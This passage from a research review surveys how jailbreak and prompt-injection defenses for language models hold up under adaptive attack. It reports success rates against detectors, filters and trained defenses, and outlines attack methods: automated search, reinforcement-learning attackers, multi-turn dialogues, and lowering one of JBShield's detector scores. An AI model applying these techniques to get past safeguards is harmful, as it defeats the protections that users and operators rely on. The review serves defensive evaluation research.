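The judges' results differ most on the first two models. In a sample of replies to Song and colleagues' own dialogues, the GPT judge's verdicts on these models matched human verdicts only 13% to 14% of the time, so its low figures are probably wrong. Llama Guard's verdicts matched more often, but it flagged over half of the harmless replies. On the two commercial models, the GPT judge matched human verdicts about 90% of the time and Llama Guard just under 80%, which makes the higher figures of about 70% more believable.

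Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks was therefore far from saturated on these models. The red teamers had recorded it against models with special defenses, while these five had only their ordinary safety training, so the replay was in some ways easier for the attacker. The judges disagreed about CoSafe, the older scripted set, on all five models. Single-try success rates were 2% to 13% as judged by Llama Guard and 24% to 56% as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

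These results cover only one point in time. Measuring how quickly a dataset stops finding failures would require replaying it on successive models from the same developer, with the same judge. No one seems to have published such a series for Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, or any replay of it on the leading models of 2026. Jain and colleagues did replay attacks on models of that generation, but the attacks were mostly prompt injections recorded shortly before on the same group of models.

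There is better evidence that failures shift between recent models, although it comes from single-message attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 discussed earlier, compared those two models and the updated Fable 5.1 on the same 7,826 harmful requests. Their weak points hardly overlapped. Opus 4.8 gave way on technical requests, such as those about ransomware, but the Fable models almost never did. Fable 5 did worst of the three on misinformation. Fable 5.1 was weakest on requests about psychological manipulation, where single persuasive messages succeeded 45.6% of the time.

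Fable 5's overall failure rate was also lower partly because it answered less often. In an adaptive search that revised its prompts after each response, Fable 5 replied to 56% of the attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91%. Among the requests each model answered, the search succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of Fable 5.1's higher failure rate. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, so the attacker can't explain why they failed on different kinds of requests. A set of attacks saved from Opus 4.8 would contain many technical requests that Fable 5 refuses and too few of the misinformation requests on which Fable 5 is weaker.

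## How far do reported defenses fall under adaptive attack?

Developers usually report how well a defense stops attacks that already exist. When other researchers have designed attacks against the same defense, the attack success rate has often risen from a few percent to more than 90%. Almost all of this evidence comes from attacks that use a single message or hide instructions in a document. Researchers have retested defenses built for whole conversations far less often.

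### Twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest retest, on twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Two of the fourteen researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had earlier broken many of the defenses for image classifiers. The twelve defenses work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a prompt that its designers optimized against known attacks.
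- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters that screen text for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspicious text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the assistant again with a harmless substitute request. If the assistant takes the same actions anyway, the instructions probably came from the injected text.

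For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they expected to work best. They used a gradient attack, which needs the model's weights, only against RPO. For the reinforcement-learning attack, they trained a language model and gave it the methods section of the defense's paper. It tried five candidate attacks per session and ran 32 sessions per case. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised earlier attempts while another model graded the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. When the defense was a filter, the search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score. People also attacked some of the defenses in an open competition.

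Eight of the defenses faced the search attack on AgentDojo, a test in which an assistant carries out tasks with tools such as email and a calendar, and reads material that may contain injected instructions. MetaSecAlign is a model in its own right, a version of Llama 3.3 70B. The other rows show defenses added to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds (%) | Search attack succeeds (%) | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
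|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 14 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 14 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 20 | 58 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 |
| MetaSecAlign | 5 | 96 | 37 | 73 |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%. The fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time against the original Llama 3.3 70B, and the search succeeded 100% of the time. MetaSecAlign therefore looked about seven times safer than the original model against the fixed attack, but hardly any safer against the search.

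The remaining four defenses did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but under the new attack, the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

The fixed attack was a single template that comes with AgentDojo. It succeeded at least 15% of the time against five of the seven defenses that Nasr and colleagues added to Gemini, so even this test showed that those five were weak. On GPT-5 Mini, however, the template never succeeded, with or without a defense. The search succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended GPT-5 Mini and between 47% and 81% of the time on the defended versions. A developer who relied on the template could have added any of these defenses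 to GPT-5 Mini and reported a perfect score, even though the model would have scored the same without them.

PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks so much legitimate material will also stop some attacks. Nasr and colleagues suspect that PIGuard's remaining advantage might disappear if its developers made it permissive enough for practical use.

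The twelve defenses don't include systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, which prevents an injection from changing the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these out because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the scenarios. Such systems suit fewer tasks, since an assistant often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

### People against automated search

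More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections in a web form and watched how the assistant responded. They beat every challenge without knowing which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario that the search attempted in only one run. Three players each attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

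Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, for instance, between 0% and 2.4% succeeded, depending on the model. Attackers still beat the defense in every scenario.

On five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter than without it. Players chose where to spend their effort, so this doesn't mean that the filter helped them, but there is little sign that it hindered them.

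### Attacks made for one model

A model with no added defense can also look much safer against old attacks than against new ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes the center's tests of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model was one of the most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks. Red teamers from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for it.

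The red teamers developed attacks on a random selection of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on other tasks from the same office. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack settings, so they exploited a weakness in the model that wasn't specific to a few tasks. On a set of five malicious tasks, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

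Other researchers found similar weaknesses in added defenses. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, got past all eight defenses they tried, each more than half the time. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared five kinds of fixed attack with six adaptive ones. They tested seven defenses on two small models and recorded the most successful attack of each type. These are the results on Qwen3 4B:

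| Defense | Best fixed attack (%) | Best adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| Spotlighting | 45.7 | 52.5 |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6 | 50.0 |
| PromptGuard | 31.2 | 57.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| MELON | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| PIGuard | 5.7 | 50.0 |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5 | 25.0 |

Averaged over the seven defenses, the success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 points.

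Not all of that rise reflects adaptation to the defenses, because the rate also rose by 11 points on the undefended Qwen model. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks, which took far more resources to run, were limited to 40 cases picked because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. This selection would have raised the adaptive rates even if both kinds of attack had been equally strong. With only 40 cases, each success changes the rate by 2.5 points.

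Case selection can't easily explain the results for individual defenses, though. On the same cases, PIGuard's failure rate rose by 44 points and Prompt Sandwiching's by 2. PIGuard looked far better than Prompt Sandwiching in the fixed test but far worse in the adaptive test. The three defenses with the best fixed scores all lost at least 20 points.

MetaSecAlign still held up best, with an attack success rate of 25%, far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues measured. The two teams tested models of different sizes, and He and colleagues allowed their search 200 queries per case, compared with 800 for Nasr and colleagues.

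### Why training on collected attacks did not generalize

Developers trained Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign on attacks they had collected or generated in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early adversarial training for images. A network trained on precomputed adversarial images resisted those images and little else. Resistance improved only when researchers computed new attacks against the network as it changed during training, and even then only against the kind of attack they had used.

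He and colleagues explain the failure in terms of what a defense examines. Let $o$ be a text that the assistant has just read, and $\phi(o)$ the features of that text which the defense responds to, such as its wording or format. The decision to block it is then

$$\delta(o)=g\big(\phi(o)\big)\in\{0,1\}$$

The attacker writes $o$ and can keep changing it until $\phi(o)$ looks harmless, while the hidden instruction stays the same. The formula leaves out the user's request, which is the only thing the attacker can't change. Training on more attacks improves $g$ only for the kinds of wording in the training set.

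One remedy is to train the model on examples written by an attack agent. He and colleagues tried this with an agent trained by reinforcement learning against Qwen3 4B. Once the agent found a formulation that worked, it kept producing close variants, so its attacks clustered around two templates. One family of attacks missing from the training set succeeded 25.7% of the time before the model was trained and 30.7% afterward. A new search for attacks against the trained model still succeeded 40% of the time.

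The results are better than He and colleagues suggest when they call this a failure. Across five supposedly unseen families, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The search had succeeded 57.5% of the time before training. Some of the improvement may not be real generalization, because the two templates the agent kept returning to were among the five families. The trained model also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 49.5% instead of 61.9%.

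RETA, a defense tested by its own developers, rewards an attack agent for finding strategies that differ from earlier ones and trains the defended model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request. Against a model trained only on fixed attacks, the adaptive attack search succeeded 50% of the time. Training on varied attacks reduced that rate to 17.5%, and the complete method reduced it to 7.5%. None of the six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time against the complete method.

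RETA clearly did better than its competitors against the same attackers. Its absolute level of safety is harder to judge, because 7.5% of 40 cases is three successful attacks, and the people who ran the attacks had also designed the defense. The Qwen model was also less useful with RETA, completing the user's task 55.8% of the time under adaptive attack, compared with 69.2% with MetaSecAlign.

### A defense broken and rebuilt

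JBShield, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, passed its designers' own adaptive test, with a reported 0% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found no code for that test and no detailed description of the attack, so they built their own.

JBShield gives each prompt two scores. The score $s_t$ measures how closely the model's internal activity matches the pattern for harmful content, and $s_j$ how closely it matches the pattern for jailbreaks. The detector raises an alarm only if both scores reach their thresholds:

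$$\text{alarm}\iff s_t\ge T_t\ \text{ and }\ s_j\ge T_j$$

An attacker therefore has to lower only one of the two scores. Derya and Sunar assumed an attacker with the model's weights and full knowledge of the detector. Their first attack only suppressed the model's tendency to refuse, and JBShield caught nearly all attempts, leaving a success rate of at most 6.1%. An attack that lowered only the harmful-content score reached 50.0%. Combining the two attacks reached 53.4%, even though the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold every time. When JBShield also corrected the model's activity after an alarm, the combined attack reached 30.7%.

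These percentages exclude prompts for which the attack produced no candidate. The combined attack and the attack on the harmful-content score each succeeded on 47 of the full 100 prompts. The detector's main weakness was that it joined its conditions with "and", and refusal suppression added little or nothing to the total.

Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement called RTV. It takes 15 measurements of how closely the model's activity matches its usual pattern of refusal, at three layers of the network and the last five tokens of the prompt. Together they form a list $\mathbf f(x)$. RTV computes how far this list lies from those of ordinary harmless prompts ($+$) and plainly harmful ones ($-$):

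$$M(x)=\min\big(d_+(x),d_-(x)\big),\qquad d_\pm(x)=\sqrt{(\mathbf f(x)-\mu_\pm)^\top\Sigma_\pm^{-1}(\mathbf f(x)-\mu_\pm)}$$

Here $\mu_\pm$ is the average list for each group, and $\Sigma_\pm$ describes how the measurements vary together. A high $M(x)$ means the prompt resembles neither group, which is typical of disguised harmful requests. RTV leaves plainly harmful prompts for the model to refuse.

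With its threshold set to flag about 5% of undisguised prompts, RTV caught all 164 attacks saved from the work on JBShield. A static benchmark would have reported only that perfect score. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its formula and threshold, and succeeded on 7 of 100 prompts. The attack took about 13 times as many steps as the one on JBShield. Most runs used nearly all of their 600 steps, so more might succeed with a larger budget, although the successful runs needed only 181 steps on average.

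RTV does worse than JBShield on some older attacks. It detected 58% of PAIR's prompts, while JBShield detected 77%. PAIR uses a language model to write fluent prompts, which are much closer to what a multi-turn attacker would send than the token strings used to attack RTV. Derya and Sunar tested only one model, and nobody else seems to have attacked RTV yet.

### Defenses built for conversations

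None of these retests used a multi-turn attack, and He and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. Developers have trained several models on attack dialogues, and *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest retest of one of these models.

Rahman and colleagues' targets included a version of Llama 3 8B trained on SafeMTData, a set of dialogues from the team behind an earlier attack called ActorAttack. In Rahman and colleagues' own attack, one language model plans different conversations, another conducts them, and a third scores every reply from 1 to 5. When the score drops, the system rewrites the last message. If a plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it to suit the conversation so far.

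| Attack | Llama 3 8B (%) | Llama 3 8B trained on SafeMTData (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 60.0 | 12.0 |
| ActorAttack | 79.0 | 21.4 |
| X-Teaming | 85.5 | 91.8 |

Training on dialogues supplied by ActorAttack's designers worked well against ActorAttack and against Crescendo, which also builds up gradually, but it gave no protection against X-Teaming.

X-Teaming had advantages besides its new approach. Rahman and colleagues tuned its settings on this same defended model, though with a different set of behaviors. It could also try many plans per behavior, and in experiments on the defended model its success rate rose from 70.7% with 10 plans to 97.6% with 40. So the difference between 21.4% and 91.8% comes partly from a larger budget, but even with 10 plans X-Teaming did far better than the two older attacks.

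Rahman and colleagues then used their attack to generate XGuard-Train, a larger training set of 30,000 dialogues. They report that models trained on part of it resisted multi-turn attacks 28.3% better than models trained on SafeMTData. This result compares the two training sets. Finding out how robust the new models are would require tuning an attack on them, as Rahman and colleagues did with the SafeMTData model.

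Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, trained the attacker and the defender together, which is closer to the adversarial training that worked for images. Over three rounds, the attacker held conversations of up to five turns with the defender, and both learned from the results. The attacker's average success rate across six models rose steadily from 58% after one round to 64% after three. Guo and colleagues measured the defended model's safety on two existing datasets, BeaverTails and CoSafe, so the scores can't show whether a fourth round of attacks would have found new weaknesses.

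More recent work tests defenses on a wider range of attacks. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 attack dialogues from five attack methods and on harmless conversations, some about sensitive subjects. Across seven multi-turn attack benchmarks, the average attack success rate was 14.5%, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model and 31.4% for the best competing defense. Attack success rates were also low for the SafeMTData model until it was tested against an unfamiliar attack, so a low average over known methods isn't enough to show how TRACE would do against a new one.

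*THRD* (2026) tests its defense against live attackers, X-Teaming and a tree-search method called Tempest. But X-Teaming follows its original protocol, so it is a general-purpose attack that wasn't redesigned to exploit how THRD works.

Results from single-message attacks are a poor guide to how a defense will do in conversation. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compares defenses that intervene while a model is running. A protective system prompt and steering the model's internal activity toward refusal both did reasonably well when attackers tried many variants of a single message, but neither did well against the multi-turn attacks Crescendo and ActorAttack. Two other interventions raised the failure rate of multi-turn attacks by about 15 and 30 percentage points.

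A detector can also do much better on recorded attack dialogues than on newly generated ones. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that examines a model's gradients. They measured how often it scored a random attack conversation higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. With real user conversations as the harmless examples, the figure was 0.76 for the recorded dialogues of Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks and 0.50 for successful new Crescendo attacks. The Crescendo attacks used no information about the detector, and Sheta and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to evade it.

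Replaying recorded attacks is an especially poor test of a defense that interferes with the attacker's feedback. D-Judge, which *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* lists among current multi-turn defenses, changes the target's replies to interrupt an attack. The messages in a recorded attack stay the same however the target replies, so only a test with a live attacker can show whether D-Judge works or whether the attacker learns to recognize the altered replies.

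### Would a real attacker be this strong?

Many of these attackers had advantages that a criminal or a curious user may lack, such as the paper describing the defense, a filter's confidence scores, or hundreds of free attempts. A defense that fails under these conditions might still be good enough in practice.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether a defense works, not how much computation it takes to break. Their attacker knows the system, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, and has plenty of computing power, so that the test measures the defense and not a particular attacker's weakness. They accept that a defense may rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is more than anyone could manage. They would not count a defense as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it in a day.

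Their results also suggest that knowledge of the defense mattered less than one might expect. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% of the time with full information. The competition's players had no such information. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so it did not need most of its budget.

The objection is stronger against the attack on JBShield, which required the model's weights and the detector's exact thresholds. Outsiders don't have these for a closed commercial system. The attack is a fair test of the claim that JBShield withstands an informed attacker, but its success rate is a poor predictor of how well the defense would hold up for a company that kept its model private.

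Many failed attempts might also get an attacker noticed or banned, a risk that none of these success rates include. With prompt injection, an attacker can avoid this risk by practicing on one system and sending only the finished attack to the victim. CAISI's attacks worked in settings that the red teamers hadn't used to develop them.

Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A developer who wants to show that a defense also slows down sophisticated ones could report how much effort a successful attack takes. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard.

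## Does feedback help the attacker, or only more attempts?

An attacker who gets past a defense on the fortieth query may have learned from the first 39, or may just have had 40 chances. Most of the adaptive attackers in these retests had both feedback and extra attempts, so their success rates don't separate the two effects. If the extra attempts account for most of the successes, a tester could get nearly the same result by sending many prewritten attacks instead of using a live attacker.

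### The resampling argument

Yang, Lee and colleagues argued in a 2025 workshop paper, *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, that repeated sampling may explain most of what multi-turn jailbreaks achieve. This summary of their argument comes from *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

Some simple arithmetic shows why the objection is serious. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% of the time with one, and attributes the improvement to adaptation. But suppose the attacker learned nothing and each turn was an independent try with a 35% chance of success. The chance that at least one of the five would succeed is

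$$1-(1-0.35)^5\approx 88\%$$

The 86% figure is an upper limit for resampling. Some requests are harder than others, so the actual rate might be well below it. Still, we can't conclude from the two success rates alone that the attacker gained anything from the replies.

Extra turns count as extra chances only if the judge scores every reply. *SEMA-Auto* includes results for GOAT, an older attack that always runs for ten turns. Across five targets, GOAT's success rate averaged 17.6% when the judge scored only the last reply and 63.0% when a success in any of the ten replies counted. *MT-JailBench* warns that the success rate of some attacks partly measures how much searching the attacker was allowed to do.

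### Folding a conversation into one message

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tested whether recorded attacks need multiple turns. They combined all the human messages from each dialogue in Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks into a single prompt, using three fixed layouts. They sent these prompts to four models and compared the results with those from replaying the original dialogues, which were judged on the last reply.

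| Target | Replayed dialogue (%) | Single message, range over three layouts (%) | Best of the three layouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 68.2–85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2–88.6 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 59.2–63.1 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 86.8–88.8 | 95.9 |

The paper's headline result, that single messages beat the dialogues by up to 17.5 points, comes from the last column. That column uses only the most harmful of three replies for each dialogue, so it compares three attempts with one. When each layout is compared separately, the single messages did better than the dialogues in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six.

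The threshold for success was also low, at 0.25 on a harm scale from 0 to 1. If only replies scoring 1 count, the single messages did worse than the dialogues in ten of the twelve comparisons. Converting a dialogue into one message therefore kept most of its ability to get an at least somewhat harmful reply, but usually made the most harmful replies rarer.

These results agree with Wei and colleagues' finding that about half the messages in a successful attack weren't needed to repeat it. They are weak evidence about whether feedback helps, because both versions reuse messages that red teamers had worked out by reading a target's replies. Some dialogues did seem to need multiple turns. Ha and colleagues found that attacks that built on an earlier refusal tended to be less effective as a single message.

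An average can also hide where extra turns help. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed attacks meant to make an AI agent send payments it shouldn't, both as single messages and as conversations. In one category, 1 of 2,184 single-message replays succeeded, compared with 112 of 2,183 conversation replays. In the other categories, attacks rarely succeeded in either form. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of conversation came from a cluster of similar attacks using one technique.

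### An attacker that never reads the replies

*SEMA* trains an attacker that plans every message without seeing any replies, which makes it harder to argue that feedback is essential. The judge scores only the target's last reply.

On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, this attacker succeeded on its first attempt 79.9% of the time against Qwen2.5 3B, 77.2% against Llama 3.1 8B and 83.3% against GPT-4.1-mini. Its average was 80.1%, compared with 39.9% for Crescendo, the best closed-loop attack in the comparison. On HarmBench, which the attacker had not trained on, it averaged 75.0% and Crescendo averaged 40.9%.

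The closed-loop attacks were at a disadvantage because they were often run as replays. Most of them held their conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, and the researchers then replayed the resulting messages on the other two models. X-Teaming held its conversations with GPT-4o, so its attacks were replays on all three models.

*SEMA-Auto*, by many of the same researchers, later tested the closed-loop attacks in live conversation with each target. X-Teaming's success rates on AdvBench were 12 to 22 points higher than before, while Crescendo's were somewhat lower. Other settings had changed too, so live conversation may not account for all of X-Teaming's rise. SEMA still led both attacks by at least 20 points on all three models.

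Reading the replies can't be a disadvantage in principle. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, point out that feedback only adds to the strategies available to an attacker, who can always ignore it. With the same budget $k$, the best closed-loop attacker must therefore do at least as well as the best open-loop one:

$$\max_{A\,\in\,\text{closed-loop}} R_k(f,A)\;\ge\;\max_{A\,\in\,\text{open-loop}} R_k(f,A)$$

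Real attackers are far from the best possible. Crescendo and X-Teaming used general-purpose models that followed written instructions, whereas SEMA's attacker was trained for the task. An attacker that responds to each reply may also follow the target when it steers the conversation toward something harmless, a problem *SEMA* calls intent drift.

Extra turns helped SEMA's attacker even though it never received a reply. Its 3B version improved as the turn limit in training rose from one to seven, then got worse at ten. The total length of the messages followed the same pattern, so some of the benefit may have come from more text.

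Other trained attackers gained less from conversation. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), where one AI agent tries to make another misuse its tools, an attacker limited to one message peaked at 73.1% on the hardest tasks during training, while one with up to three turns peaked at 77.4%. EMBER's two-message version did much worse at jailbreaking than its one-message version.

### Learning before the conversation

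SEMA's success doesn't vindicate old sets of dialogues, although both consist of messages fixed in advance. Its attacker had received a great deal of feedback during training, when the researchers ran its planned conversations against a model $f_0$ and rewarded the plans that worked. Its messages come from

$$(q_1,\dots,q_T)\sim A_{\theta^*(f_0)}(\cdot\mid y)$$

The formula contains no replies from the target under test, but the weights $\theta^*$ depend on thousands of replies from $f_0$, which was Llama 3.1 8B in the main experiments. The high success rates show that what worked on Llama also worked on two other models with fairly weak defenses.

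Feedback mostly didn't help the attacker against better-defended models. *SEMA-Auto* reports AdvBench results for attackers trained only on Llama 3.1 8B and for attackers retrained on the target model. SEMA-Auto's own attacker reads every reply before writing its next message and decides when to stop, so the results also show what reading the replies adds.

| Target | SEMA, trained on Llama (%) | SEMA, retrained on target (%) | SEMA-Auto, trained on Llama (%) | SEMA-Auto, retrained on target (%) |
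|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.5 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.0 | 70.6 | 4.6 | 76.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.1 | 59.2 | 1.7 | 61.5 |

Retraining raised the success rates by 46 to 72 points. Reading the replies added 2 to 14 points after retraining but made almost no difference without it. Recorded dialogues resemble the attackers trained on Llama because their messages were fitted to another model, and the dialogues can't be retrained.

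The improvement required retraining SEMA-Auto's attacker. The training settings imply that this took about 34,000 conversations with each target, even though a test then counts only one attempt per request.

Four-fifths of the AdvBench requests had also appeared in training. Neither attacker trained on HarmBench, and the tests on it added GPT-6 Astra as a fourth target. There, the retrained SEMA succeeded 26% to 62% of the time, depending on the target, and the retrained SEMA-Auto succeeded 38% to 81% of the time. Under a stricter judge, the ranges were 18% to 21% for SEMA and 19% to 34% for SEMA-Auto. SEMA-Auto did better on every target under both judges, but its smallest lead was 1.3 percentage points.

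This lead may not come from the replies alone, because the two attackers also started from different base models and learned from different scoring models. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, which neither had trained on, SEMA-Auto beat SEMA by 76.0% to 54.8% on AdvBench. A version of SEMA-Auto built on a smaller Llama model reached only 58.1%, so much of the 21-point lead may have come from the choice of base model.

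Access to the replies doesn't guarantee that training will work, either. The researchers retrained a third attacker that also reads replies against GPT-6 Astra, and it succeeded on only 4.2% of AdvBench requests. SEMA reached 59.8% without reading any replies.

### Learning from failed attempts

Better evidence that feedback helps attackers comes from experiments that hold the number of attempts fixed. In the control by Jain and colleagues, for example, only attackers who could see their history won.

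Novikova and colleagues tested memory within multi-turn attacks. After each turn, a judge scores the target's reply for risk. If the score hasn't risen, the program deletes that turn from the target's copy of the conversation and tries another message. The attacker keeps a short summary of what it tried and why it failed. Each run allows 20 queries to the target, including those in deleted turns, and an attack on a task counts as successful if at least one of five runs succeeds.

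| Rejected turns in the target's copy | What the attacker keeps about them | Success within five runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Short summary | 51.1 |
| Deleted | Judge's explanation | 48.3 |
| Deleted | Nothing | 36.1 |
| Not deleted | Short summary | 35.6 |

With the same number of queries, letting the attacker remember its failures added 12 to 15 points. The summary alone added nothing when the failed turns stayed in the target's copy of the conversation. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that a target with memory of earlier attempts was harder to attack. The sample was small, and half of each figure comes from about 15 tasks, so one task moves the result by more than three points.

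Novikova and colleagues offer these results as an answer to the resampling argument. The results are evidence against the view that repeated tries explain everything, since attackers with equal budgets performed very differently. But all four versions hold conversations, and the researchers left a comparison with single messages, resampled at the same budget, to future work. The attack also involves plenty of resampling, because the program discards about half of all turns. The researchers describe the attack as "limited rejection sampling with memory".

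Explanations of why an attempt had failed were more useful to the attacker than the judge's risk score, which was a poor guide to progress. On HarmBench, once a reply scored above the lowest fifth of the scale, later success became two to five times as likely, but higher scores added little. Conversations that reached the top fifth without success later succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that peaked in the middle. An attacker could tell from the score whether the target had begun to engage with the request, but not how close it was to complying.

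Feedback also helped in prompt injection, though less than the results first suggest. Zhang and colleagues let a trained attacker insert up to three injections into the material an assistant read during a task. The attacker could revise each one after seeing what the assistant did. Over 1,187 cases, the attacker succeeded 38.75% of the time with full feedback and 29.57% with none.

When the researchers replaced the attacker's history with history from other tasks, the success rate fell only to 35.97%. Information from earlier attempts at the same task therefore accounts for about 3 of the 9 points. The attacker was trained with feedback, so removing all of it may have hurt performance partly because the situation was unfamiliar. The experiment used one random seed and one small target model.

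### Separating turns, attempts and feedback

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different kinds of adaptation on targets of different strength. When a planned dialogue already works four times out of five on a weak model, using the target's replies can't raise the success rate much. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the attackers without history faced stronger models and never succeeded, so feedback had far more room to help. The attack budgets also differed. SEMA made a single attempt after extensive training, while the attacker in *Reject, Remember, Retry* had no special training and at most 100 queries per task.

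SEMA and its retrained versions are strong evidence that optimizing an attack before the conversation helps the attacker. The history experiments support adapting between attempts, especially when the target has no record of the failed ones. There is less evidence for adapting within one continuous conversation, as the bookshop customer did. SEMA-Auto's lead has other possible causes, and task-specific history gave only a small benefit in the injection study.

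*SIR* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, uses a design that could help. It gives its attacker ten rounds both with and without strategies drawn from earlier failures, so the number of attempts can't explain the difference. A test of multi-turn attacks would also have to vary the turns. With 20 queries per behavior, it could compare five attackers:

| Attacker | Conversations | Messages in each | Replies the attacker may use |
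|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled messages | 20 | 1 | None |
| Revised messages | 20 | 1 | All earlier ones |
| Planned dialogues | 4 | 5 | None |
| Live dialogues | 4 | 5 | Those in the current conversation |
| Live dialogues with memory | 4 | 5 | All earlier ones |

Comparing resampled messages with planned dialogues would measure how much extra turns help without feedback. Comparing planned dialogues with live ones would measure how much feedback helps within a conversation, and adding memory would measure what carries over from one conversation to the next. Plotting success against the number of queries would show how much of it came from more attempts alone.

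All five attackers would need the same base model and a judge that scores every reply. Each would also need its own training under the test conditions, so that none loses only because it lacks its usual feedback. Running the comparison twice, once with attackers trained on the target and once with attackers trained on a different model, would show how much of their success came from learning before the test.

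## Can results from adaptive attackers be compared?

Running those five attackers under matched conditions would take far more work than replaying recorded dialogues. Fixed tests are also easy to repeat, and for some comparisons they are more precise.

### What fixed tests do well

A replay of Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks sends about 2,900 messages to a target. Retraining SEMA-Auto's attacker took about 34,000 conversations with each target before the test began. A team can usually run the replay on every new version of a model, and another team with the same file can repeat it.

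Because every target gets the same messages, testers can compare targets dialogue by dialogue. Suppose, in an invented example, that an old version of a model fails on 50 of 500 recorded dialogues and a new version fails on 65. If the two versions had faced separate samples of attacks, this difference of 3 percentage points would be only 1.5 times its standard error, and it could easily be chance. Now suppose that both versions faced the same 500 dialogues and that 45 of the failures were the same. Then $b=5$ dialogues broke only the old version and $c=20$ broke only the new one. The standard error of the difference is

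$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}=\frac{\sqrt{25-15^2/500}}{500}\approx 0.0099$$

The same 3-point difference is now three times the standard error, which is fairly strong evidence that the new version is worse at resisting these attacks. An adaptive attacker writes different messages for each version, so testers can match results only by behavior and lose some of this precision.

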